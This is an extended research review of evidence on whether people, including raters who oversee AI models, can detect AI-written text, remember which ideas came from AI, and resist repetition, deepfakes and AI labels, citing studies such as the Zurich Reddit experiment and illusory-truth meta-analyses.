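Feedback seems to matter most for learning to recognise synthetic content. Tan and colleagues gave none, and participants' accuracy barely changed between the first five images (63.2%) and the last five (64.2%). *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes earlier work by Chein and colleagues, which found that greater exposure to mixed human and AI content online does not improve detection and may make AI text seem more human. In everyday reading, raters aren't told which articles a model wrote.

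People without feedback may also have little idea how well they are doing. In the Czech experiment, those without feedback made the most mistakes when they were most confident, and did worse than chance at the highest confidence rating. Several were consistently wrong, presumably because they had noticed a real difference between the passages but attributed it to the wrong source. The non-experts hired by Russell and colleagues performed at about chance, yet rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The experts, who were nearly always right on the same articles, averaged 4.39.

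Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for images than for text. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy rose from about 30% when people were quite unsure to 82% when they were certain. Most people caught the images made by two of the six generators, so some of this rise may reflect people recognising obvious fakes. A confident judgment that a picture is synthetic therefore deserves more weight than the same judgment about a paragraph, at least from someone who has never checked how often their judgments are right.

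### When nobody has asked

All these participants knew that some of the items might be synthetic. Ordinary readers don't get that warning, which can make a large difference to accuracy. In a small experiment by Kober, Streit and Wood that Ramos includes, 21 women talked with a partner who was either a person or a chatbot. Accuracy was 85% among those who knew in advance that the partner might be an AI, and 52% among those who didn't.

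Some readers raise the question of AI authorship unprompted. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and no more than 5.7% in any other category. Some reviewers gave concrete grounds, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. Dibia had no way of knowing who wrote the books, so the study can't show how often the reviewers were right.

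The best-known covert test took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling anyone. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments. For each post, language models drafted sixteen replies, another model chose one, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on other models' guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history on Reddit. In about 43% of the comments, the AI accounts claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a profession or a past trauma.

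The accounts were active for four months, and the researchers contacted the moderators only after the study had ended. Users gave the accounts "deltas", which the forum uses to mark comments that changed someone's mind, reportedly 6 to 12 per account. This suggests that many readers thought the accounts were people, but it doesn't provide a detection rate. Jaidka and Ahmed coded the comments, not the readers' reactions. Readers who had doubts may not have mentioned them, and a delta doesn't show whether the user who gave it thought the account was a person.

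Moderators and users objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities, and the profiling of people who had never agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. But asking for consent in the usual way would make detection harder to study, because it would tell participants what to look for. The chatbot experiment suggests that knowing this could be enough to take people from guessing to detecting fairly well.

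### Which overseers can rely on it

For most raters, this evidence supports the pessimistic view. Someone who reads unlabelled health articles at home often won't know which were synthetic, and so will fail Wilson and Brekke's first condition. The evidence doesn't refute Mercier's optimism, since the filter he describes applies to the claim and not its author, but people's ability to spot AI gives his view little support.

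Editors and others who work on AI prose every day are better placed to recognise it. If the results of Russell and colleagues still hold for current models, they could identify most AI-written articles they read carefully, though probably not AI ideas that a person has written up. Doctors approving AI-written scan reports and raters reviewing model answers already know where the text came from, so their difficulty is judging how it has influenced them.

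The findings also give companies a reason to prefer outside measurement to questionnaires. Suppose a company asks its raters what share of their reading was synthetic, and the true figure is 10%. Out of 1,000 articles, the neutral reader from the table flags 60 synthetic ones and 360 human ones as synthetic, and so would sincerely answer 42%.

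## Do people remember which ideas came from AI?

A rater who notices in March that a chatbot wrote an article recommending early scans for back pain can discount it immediately. But if the rater doesn't compare Answer A with Answer B until June, they can discount the article then only if they still connect their belief in early scans with AI-written text.

### How people work out where a memory came from

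In 1993, the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the source monitoring framework, which starts from the premise that memories don't include a record of their source. Johnson and Mitchell, in *Source Monitoring*, explain that people infer a memory's source from its contents: sights and sounds, the place and time, feelings, and traces of mental effort. Memories of things people saw usually have more perceptual detail than memories of things they imagined, which hold more traces of the effort of imagining. These are only tendencies, because some dreams are more vivid than some real events.

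A rater who heard about scans from a physiotherapist may remember a voice, a treatment room and a sore back. If the rater read an AI-written article and a human-written one on the same phone in the same week, they would have far fewer details to tell the two apart. Johnson and Mitchell note that people make more source errors when the sources are similar in meaning or appearance, and when they were paying only partial attention. A memory with no details of who, where or when may not feel like a memory, and people may mistake it for general knowledge. The rater would then have no reason to wonder where the belief about scans came from.

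People can also use reasoning to work out where a memory came from. In one of Johnson and Mitchell's examples, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. This checking takes time, and people mostly do it when a mistake would have serious consequences. A rater with fifty comparisons left will probably go with their first impression.

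### Taking someone else's idea for one's own

The best-known source error is unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in which a person produces someone else's idea and believes it is new. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested for it in 1989. In their first experiment, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), each person in a group had to come up with four ideas without repeating any they had already heard. Across the experiments, participants mistook other people's ideas for their own in 3 to 9% of cases. They did so more often when writing than when speaking, according to The Marginalian (2014).

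How often people plagiarise depends heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. When they later tried to recall their own words and find new ones, they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. This shows that people can mistake a computer's words for their own, but not that they do so more readily than with another person's words, because the puzzles may account for the difference. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports that perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people try to remember all affect this error, as the framework predicts.

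People also make the opposite mistake and credit their own ideas to a partner, so a wish to take credit can't be the whole explanation. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, describes source monitoring as the most plausible explanation.

### Separating memory from guessing

Someone who says "a chatbot told me that" and is right may have remembered it or may have guessed. Psychologists estimate the two separately with a model that Sarafoglou, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, describe. People first study items from two sources, A and B. They then see those items mixed with new ones, and answer "A", "B" or "new" for each. The model has four probabilities:

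- D is the probability of recognising an item.
- d is the probability of recalling the source of an item one has recognised.
- b is the probability of guessing that an unrecognised item is old.
- g is the probability of guessing "A" when one doesn't recall the source.

For an item that really came from source A, the probability of answering "A" is:

P("A") = Dd + D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

Suppose A stands for AI-written articles and B for human-written ones, and the rater knew at the time which was which. Let D = 0.8, d = 0.3, b = 0.3 and g = 0.5.

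| How the rater arrives at "AI" | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the claim and recalls its source | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Recognises the claim, forgets its source, guesses "AI" | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Doesn't recognise the claim, guesses "old", guesses "AI" | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.55 |

Out of 100 claims from AI-written articles, the rater correctly attributes 55 to AI, but remembers the source of only 24 and guesses the other 31 correctly. The rater attributes another 31 to human authors and mistakes the remaining 14 for claims they haven't seen before.

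A guessing habit can look like good or bad memory. A rater who usually assumes that a person wrote things might guess "AI" only 20% of the time when unsure (g = 0.2). The rater would then correctly identify the source of about 36% of the AI-written claims and 74% of the human-written ones, even though their memory for both is the same.

These figures are optimistic for ordinary reading, where nobody tells the rater which articles are synthetic. The neutral reader in the previous section flagged 60 of every 100 synthetic articles and 40 of every 100 human ones. If that reader later recalls the source of 24% of the claims, regardless of how they classified the article, they will remember about 14 of every 100 synthetic articles and about 10 of every 100 human ones as AI-written.

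### What people remember a week after working with a chatbot

The most direct evidence comes from Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*. They gave 184 people in the United States and Britain eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of a few keywords each, then wrote a sentence explaining each one. They used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its words and could only delete from them. When they worked without it, the software blocked pasting.

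About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. They said whether they remembered working on each one and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence had been their own or had come with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would be about remembering earlier ideas. The researchers used a regression to estimate how often people named the right source:

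| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report the differences as changes in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When participants had come up with an idea and explained it themselves, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were about 12 to 1. Those odds were 95% lower when the participant had explained a chatbot's idea, and 86% lower when the chatbot had explained the participant's idea. The odds of correctly identifying the sentence's source were 65% and 63% lower in the same two cases. When the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence, participants did better than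 in the mixed cases, but their odds were still about 70% lower for the idea and about a quarter lower for the sentence than when they had supplied both themselves.

The 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing. People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually believed a week later that the idea was theirs.

I think much of this pattern reflects how people guess rather than how much they remember. At the test, participants saw the sentence but not the original keywords. If they had forgotten where the idea came from, they may have assumed it came from whoever wrote the sentence. That assumption is correct only when the same source produced both the idea and the sentence, so accuracy would fall in the mixed cases and recover in the last row even if memory were equally good throughout.

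The sensitivity measure from the previous section can be applied here by counting the answer "AI" as a hit when the idea was the chatbot's and as a false alarm when it was the participant's. For sentences the participants wrote, the hit rate is 37.7% and the false-alarm rate is 7.6%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. For sentences the chatbot wrote, the rates are 79.3% and 36.0%, and d′ is about 1.2. People could tell the chatbot's ideas from their own about equally well in both cases, but they leaned towards answering "mine" when they had written the sentence and "AI" when the chatbot had written it.

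Zindulka and colleagues recommend working either with AI throughout or without it, because they think consistency supports memory. The calculation suggests that consistency may only make people's guesses correct more often. For overseers, the direction of the error matters more. An editor who takes an argument from a chatbot and writes it up themselves will tend to remember it as their own, and readers are also least likely to spot the AI's contribution in this case.

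Using the chatbot also made people forget more of the work itself. The estimated chance that they remembered working on a solution was 97.6% when they had done both steps alone and 87.9% when the chatbot had helped with both.

Participants were fairly sure of their answers even where they were mostly wrong. For chatbot ideas that they had written up themselves, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. At the end, they overestimated their overall scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Their estimates for ideas were also almost unrelated to their actual scores, so asking people how good their memory is would not identify those with reliable answers.

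The researchers also fitted a version of the source memory model with separate estimates for ideas and sentences. People recognised 86% of each. They recalled the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they said "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. The model didn't fully reproduce how answers varied between items, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular solution.

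Some of the correct answers may not have come from memory, since about 58% of participants said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or text length. Zindulka and colleagues counter that participants correctly identified the source of 80 to 90% of the sentences, far more than the 50 to 55% typical when people try to detect AI text. That comparison isn't quite fair, because people know how they write, and the detection studies used strangers' prose. Real memory for the source of sentences could therefore be below 62%.

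The experiment also did not test people working with a human partner. It compared working with a chatbot to working alone, and people may forget a colleague's contributions just as badly.

### Readers who had no reason to notice the source

Raters mostly read synthetic content, which takes less effort than writing with a chatbot. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers remember if a text came from an AI or a human when nobody asks them to. At the University of Mannheim, they had 101 German speakers imagine that they were preparing for a pub quiz. The participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content, and then 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. They then took a surprise test, with 42 new statements mixed in, and had to say which site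 each statement had come from.

The test measures which sources people confuse. Someone who remembers only that a statement about volleyball came from a chatbot will confuse ChatGPT with Gemini more often than with Wikipedia. Someone who remembers nothing about the source will make both mistakes equally often.

Participants remembered the statements well, with a recognition probability of 0.79. They recalled the specific website with a probability of 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. When they had forgotten the website, they recalled an AI author with a probability of 0.00 and a human author with a probability of 0.12. Under the model, these estimates imply that participants attributed about 45 of every 100 AI-written statements to one of the AI sites, and that they were guessing in all but about one of those cases.

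Metzger and colleagues point out that participants hardly remembered the websites either, so they may have ignored sources of every kind. The study is therefore weak evidence that people are worse at remembering AI than other sources. Either way, a rater who later wants to discount AI-written claims will struggle to do so if they don't remember which claims came from AI.

Readers may not remember an explicit AI label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the participants whose text came with an AI source later said that no source had been given. Another 159 said there had been one, and 135 of them, or about 35% of everyone shown the label, named ChatGPT or AI in general.

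### When AI supplies a false detail

People can also remember something an AI system told them as part of an event they saw. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and then tested their memory of it. Before the test, everyone except a control group answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. The questions came from a survey, a scripted chatbot, or a generative chatbot. One misleading question asked about a security camera at the spot where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had told the generative chatbot to agree with participants' answers and reinforce them. If someone said there was a camera, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably recorded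 the car.

| Group | False memories at once | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading details. The generative chatbot's effect lasted the week, as Chan and colleagues stress, but the control group's false memories nearly doubled over that week, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 points to 16. The experiment also tested an extreme case, because the chatbot had instructions to back up whatever the witness said. Chatbots don't always damage memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) found that witnesses remembered more in a later interview if a chatbot had first taken them through a short set of questions.

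Images can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. Each group's second set was either the same photographs, the same photographs with half of them altered by AI, or short AI-generated videos made from one of those two sets. The edits included adding a military vehicle and changing a woman's expression. Participants then answered questions about the originals. People who saw the originals twice had false memories for 18.9% of the questions about the 12 photographs that had an altered version, compared with 31.4% for those who saw the edited images and 38.7% for those who saw videos of the edited images.

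Some of that gap may exist because the control group saw the original photographs a second time. Still, participants who saw altered images remembered false details even though the images were labeled "AI-enhanced" and the researchers had told them to expect filtered versions. They knew that AI had changed something, but not what it had changed.

Whether people read AI content or discuss it with a chatbot may also matter. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), by mostly the same team, 180 people read a news article and then read an AI summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. False details produced the most false memories when they came up in the chatbot discussion. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the increase from a misleading summary was small enough that it could have been due to chance.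 With 36 people in each group and only an immediate test, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

None of these experiments asked participants where they thought a false detail had come from. Some may have confused the chatbot's account with the video, while others may have forgotten that part of the video and trusted the "police chatbot". Either would be a problem for a doctor who reads a patient's notes and then approves an AI summary of them from memory. If the summary mentions an allergy that isn't in the notes, the doctor may remember seeing it there.

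### When a claim outlasts the doubt about its source

Psychologists have long known that a message can become more persuasive with time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers a film about the Battle of Britain. On some questions, the film had moved the soldiers' opinions further after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland called this a sleeper effect, and suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film as propaganda, then forgotten where they had learned its contents.

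Hovland and Walter Weiss tested a similar idea in 1951 by giving people the same articles attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. At first, the trustworthy source changed more minds, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. Herbert Kelman and Hovland then found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. This suggests that people could still recall the source but no longer thought of it when they considered the claim.

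Later experiments often failed to find the effect, which turned out to need fairly specific conditions. The message has to be persuasive by itself, the reason to doubt it has to be strong enough to block its influence at first, and the doubt then has to fade faster than the message. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found a stronger effect when people learned that the source was untrustworthy only after receiving the message, and when they were willing and able to think about the message.

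Suppose the scan articles would push the rater 2 points towards Answer B, but the rater knows that AI wrote them and takes off 1.5 points. The articles then move the rating by only half a point:

influence in March = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5

By June, the rater retains 60% of the articles' effect but only 20% of the discount:

influence in June = 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9

The articles now influence the rating nearly twice as much, even though the rater has forgotten much of them. If the discount had faded at the same rate as the message, the influence would have dropped to 0.3.

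Synthetic content could meet these conditions. Metzger and colleagues cite several studies in which people trusted or valued content less when they believed AI had produced it, and their own participants remembered trivia far better than its origin. But none of the experiments in this section followed people's beliefs over time, so a sleeper effect for AI-written claims remains a prediction. A label at the top of an article should also weaken the effect, because it comes before the message. If the rater never realised that AI wrote the articles, they never discounted them, and the full 2 points counted from the start.

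### From a week to several months

These experiments mostly tested memory for material that participants had made or studied, and none of the AI experiments tested it much more than a week later. A rater who skims health articles for months pays less attention than those participants did and reads far more. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that poor attention harms memory for the source more than recognition of the item. I therefore expect casual readers to remember sources worse than Zindulka's participants, and perhaps about as badly as those in Mannheim.

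Casual readers also forget more of the claims themselves. A forgotten article may not affect a rating, but it can still make a claim feel familiar, as the next section explains.

These tests give every item one correct source, but over months of reading, a rater may meet the same claim in several places. The claim about scans might have appeared in eleven AI-written articles, two human-written ones and a conversation with a friend. A rater who remembered only the friend would be correct but would leave out all thirteen articles.

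The filter Mercier describes can't make up for a forgotten source here, because the claim about early scans sounds sensible enough to pass it. Readers without medical training have little basis for judging the claim except who made it, so if they forget the source, they lose their best reason to doubt it.

If companies asked raters afterward which of their ideas came from AI, many of the answers would be guesses. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka similarly calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose AI use from memory and recommends that they record it as they work.

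## Does repetition raise belief, and do warnings or labels undo it?

By June, the rater may have forgotten every article about scans, but the claim that early scans catch problems may still feel familiar. People tend to judge a statement truer because they have met it before, and familiarity alone can have this effect. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Warnings and labels could help if they give readers a reason to discount the claim and readers act on that reason.

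### Why a familiar claim seems truer

The psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated that repetition raises belief in 1977. College students rated the truth of 60 plausible statements over three sessions, two weeks apart. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give two examples: lithium is the lightest of all metals, which is true, and the capybara is the largest of the marsupials, which is false (it is a rodent). Some statements were repeated in later sessions, and others appeared only once. The students rated the repeated statements as truer each time, and their ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

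The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people read, recall or understand something. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Experimenters can produce a similar effect without repetition by printing a statement in a more legible font. They can also reverse the effect by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood.

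Judging a claim by how easy it is to process is often sensible. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so people are likely to hear the true one more often. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* adds that people tend to choose friends and newspapers they can trust. Relying on ease fails when an advertiser pays to repeat a misleading claim, and it could also fail when a few language models write hundreds of articles containing the same mistake.

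The other main explanation, Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom's referential theory, concerns connections in memory. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, illustrate it with the sentence "The pan-American highway is the longest road in the world". Most readers already connect the highway with roads, but not with "longest". Reading the sentence builds that connection, so the next time its parts fit together better and it is easier to process. Both accounts can be right, because the referential theory explains where some of the fluency comes from.

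### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated an average effect of g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The statistic g is the gap between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, g converts into the chance that a repeated statement outranks a new one:

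chance = Φ(g / √2) = Φ(0.26) ≈ 60%

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose two answers are otherwise equal and raters pick the one whose main claim seems truer. If they had encountered one of the claims before, they would pick that answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The real figure is probably lower, because most experiments average each person's ratings over many statements, which hides much of the variation in single judgments.

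The effect of repetition on belief is well established, but estimates of its size are approximate. Small studies tended to report larger effects, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. An earlier review found that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant result, which also suggests that some null results are missing. The correction that Ye and colleagues used is less accurate when results vary widely, as these did. They also had to fill in missing statistics for many studies, and the average effect ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on their assumptions.

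The estimate also applies only to a single earlier exposure, because Ye and colleagues excluded studies in which people encountered a statement several times before the test.

### What makes it larger or smaller

The averages below are raw, while the last column comes from an analysis that held the other conditions constant.

| What varied | Average effect (g) | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
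| Task at first exposure | Reading or listening 0.47; unrelated task 0.42; judging truth 0.10 | Yes, smaller after judging truth |
| Warning before first exposure | None 0.44; warning 0.34 | No |
| Warning before the test | None 0.37; warning 0.38 | No |
| Cue to a statement's truth | None 0.43; "true" 0.70; "false" −0.18 | Yes for "false", doubtful for "true" |
| Delay before the test | None 0.46; same day 0.33; two days to a week 0.36; longer 0.25 | Only between same day and same week |
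| Wording | Identical 0.36; reworded 0.63 | No |
| Material | Plain statements 0.41; news headlines 0.17; opinions and marketing claims 0.47 | Yes, smaller for headlines than for plain statements |
| Actual truth | True 0.46; false 0.33 | No |

Repetition barely raised belief in a statement when people had judged its truth the first time they saw it. This is probably because judging truth makes people draw on what they know and rely less on how easily the statement reads. This protection seems to wear off after about two days.

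Still, prompts to think about accuracy may help overseers whose job is to check facts. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which such prompts protected professional content moderators from the effect of repetition. But repetition should have its usual influence on a rater who isn't judging truth, such as one scoring answers for tone or reading about back pain after work.

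Cues that a statement was false worked even better. The average effect was −0.18, meaning that people later rated those statements as less true than statements they had never seen. In an exploratory breakdown, feedback at the end of the first phase lowered the effect the most, by 1.12. Signs that a source was unreliable lowered it by 0.73, and phrases such as "it is unlikely that" lowered it by 0.57. Labels, including tags such as "disputed by a third-party fact-checker", made no reliable difference. Each estimate is based on only 5 to 16 results, so the ranking could easily change.

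General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference either. This conflicts with a 2020 experiment in which Jalbert and colleagues reduced the effect by warning people before they first read the statements. Ye and colleagues suggest that the pooled comparison may miss such a benefit because a warning adds little for people who are already judging truth. The comparison is also weak because 162 of the 366 results came from studies that didn't make clear whether participants were warned at first exposure.

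The effect didn't reliably shrink with time. It averaged 0.25 in tests more than a week after the first exposure, and some experiments have found it months later. That matters for the rater, who is likely to forget where a claim came from well before June. Being more intelligent or being paid to be accurate doesn't seem to reduce the effect much.

### Knowledge, convictions and implausible claims

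Repetition can raise belief even in statements that contradict what people know, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard", and in claims that go against their convictions. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed people a mix of claims typical of climate scientists and climate sceptics. Fifteen minutes later, participants rated these and some new claims on a scale from 1 to 6. In the second experiment, the 110 participants who accepted climate science gave sceptical claims an average of about 3.0 when new and 3.65 when they had seen them once before, just above the midpoint of 3.5. Scientific claims still scored higher (about 3.9 when new and 4.6 when repeated), so people's convictions affected their ratings more than repetition did.

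One study found that repetition did not increase belief in implausible claims like "The earth is a perfect square", while a later one found that it increased belief in plausible and implausible claims equally. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) offer an explanation for the difference. If nearly everyone rates a claim as definitely false, the ratings have little room to move, so the effect looks smaller even if repetition works in the same way.

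Bowes and Fazio tested whether repetition raises belief in conspiracy theories. In an earlier experiment, the effect of repetition was about four times larger for trivia than for conspiracy theories, but the trivia was also more plausible. Bowes and Fazio matched the two kinds of claim for plausibility and tested 296 people. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.08 points on a six-point scale for conspiracy claims and by 0.15 for false trivia. The difference was not significant in the main analysis, though a more detailed analysis showed a slightly larger effect for trivia. Ratings for both kinds of claim stayed on the "false" side of the scale.

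The filter that Mercier describes therefore still largely protects people from believing absurd claims, whether or not the claims are repeated. It offers less protection against moderately plausible claims, such as the advice to get an early scan, whose ratings can shift the most.

Repetition can make opinions seem truer, depending on how people read them. Riesthuis and Woods ran three experiments with 552 participants, using opinions such as the claim that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s. When participants first sorted statements by topic, repetition made the opinions seem truer, as it did with facts. When they first had to decide whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, the effect disappeared for the opinions they had recognised as such. Some general opinions seemed less true when repeated. An overseer who recognises "early scans give peace of mind" as an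 opinion may therefore be less swayed by its repetition than one who sorts it by topic, as a statement about back pain.

### Many articles making the same point

Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice, whereas someone who reads health articles for months could meet the same advice dozens of times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked them a week later how true the statements were. Belief kept rising with the number of repetitions, but by less each time. It roughly followed a logarithmic curve:

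rating = a + b × log(n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier exposures, a is the rating of a new statement, and b sets how steeply belief rises. On this curve, the eleven AI-written articles in favour of scans would raise the rater's belief about 3.6 times as much as one article would (log 12 / log 2). The trivia experiments presented all the exposures within about an hour, and the curve could look different for articles spread over months.

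Repetition can also put readers off. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which one newspaper article repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Some readers took this as an attempt to persuade them and became more resistant. *The Trajectory of Truth* suggests that people may discount a feeling of ease when its cause is obvious. Readers are less likely to notice repetition across eleven separate articles when the claim is reworded and appears under different headlines on different websites.

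Repetition can raise belief even when the claim is reworded. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of identical and reworded repetition, though only 16 results tested rewording. The referential theory predicts this as long as the meaning stays the same, and so does the fluency account if the idea becomes easier to process. *Illusory implications* argues more broadly that incidental exposure to an idea can induce a belief.

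A language model can easily write the same advice in a hundred different ways. If a rater takes these versions to be separate sources, repetition could raise belief both by making the advice feel familiar and by making it look like a consensus. But no published experiment appears to have measured how much more people believe a claim after reading many AI-written versions of it. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) comes closest, but the readers in its simulated social network were language models.

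The same paper also notes that repetition can make things seem more likeable or important as well as truer, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Most experiments on the illusory truth effect include no check for whether they are measuring this instead. The distinction matters little to a company that asks raters which answer is better overall, because either effect would favour the familiar answer.

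### Watching a video you know is fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people can set aside content they know is synthetic and unreliable. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a video of a local official named John Carter apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers made the video by swapping another actor's face onto the footage. In the third, an AI-generated video showed a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat.

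Before the video, some participants read that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning at all. A control group in the first two experiments watched a real version of the bar scene in which noise hid the confession. Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 to +3 and explained their answers. The table gives the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason:

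| Experiment | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% | not tested |

The specific warning clearly helped. In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with it, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning thus removed about 63% of the video's effect:

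(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

But part of the effect remained, even among people who said the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the warning said the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on the confession to conclude that Carter was guilty.

This may be less irrational than it sounds. The 52 apparently included people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake, and someone who is unsure can reasonably give a confession some weight. Carter was also fictional, so participants had to imagine a world in which he existed and someone had faked his confession. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have lost track of this, though none of the written explanations suggested it.

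The generic warning lowered guilt ratings by about as much as the specific warning, although it didn't make people more likely to call the video fake. It also lowered guilt ratings for a genuine video of the confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. For that reason, Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings.

The same researchers, with Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), tested whether discrediting the person in a deepfake helps when knowing that the video is fake isn't enough. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports their two experiments, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver.

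In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. British participants trusted the Indian accent slightly more, perhaps because flaws in a synthetic voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent. The researchers had expected prejudice to make them trust it less. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her and warning that the video was a deepfake each lowered guilt ratings, but together they removed only about half of the effect that the video had with a respected witness and no warning. The warning also had less effect when the witness already seemed unreliable.

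Spearing and colleagues think the accusation lingers because people who reject the video have no one else to suspect of driving the car. Ordinary misinformation also often keeps influencing people's reasoning after a clear correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

### Labels that say only "AI"

Most labels for synthetic content give its origin, not whether it is true. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read one of four GPT-4o messages about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers labeled the same text as written by an expert AI model, labeled it as written by a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled.

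The messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The AI label could still have reduced the messages' effect, but probably by no more than about a fifth. Disbelief in the AI label can't explain the result, because 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. The main exception was older people, who responded less to the message when the label named an AI than when it named a human.

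Ignoring the label may have been reasonable here. The messages relied on evidence and argument, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in them. A sound argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. The label also described the model as an expert. Since the policies weren't very polarising, participants probably had few firm opinions to defend.

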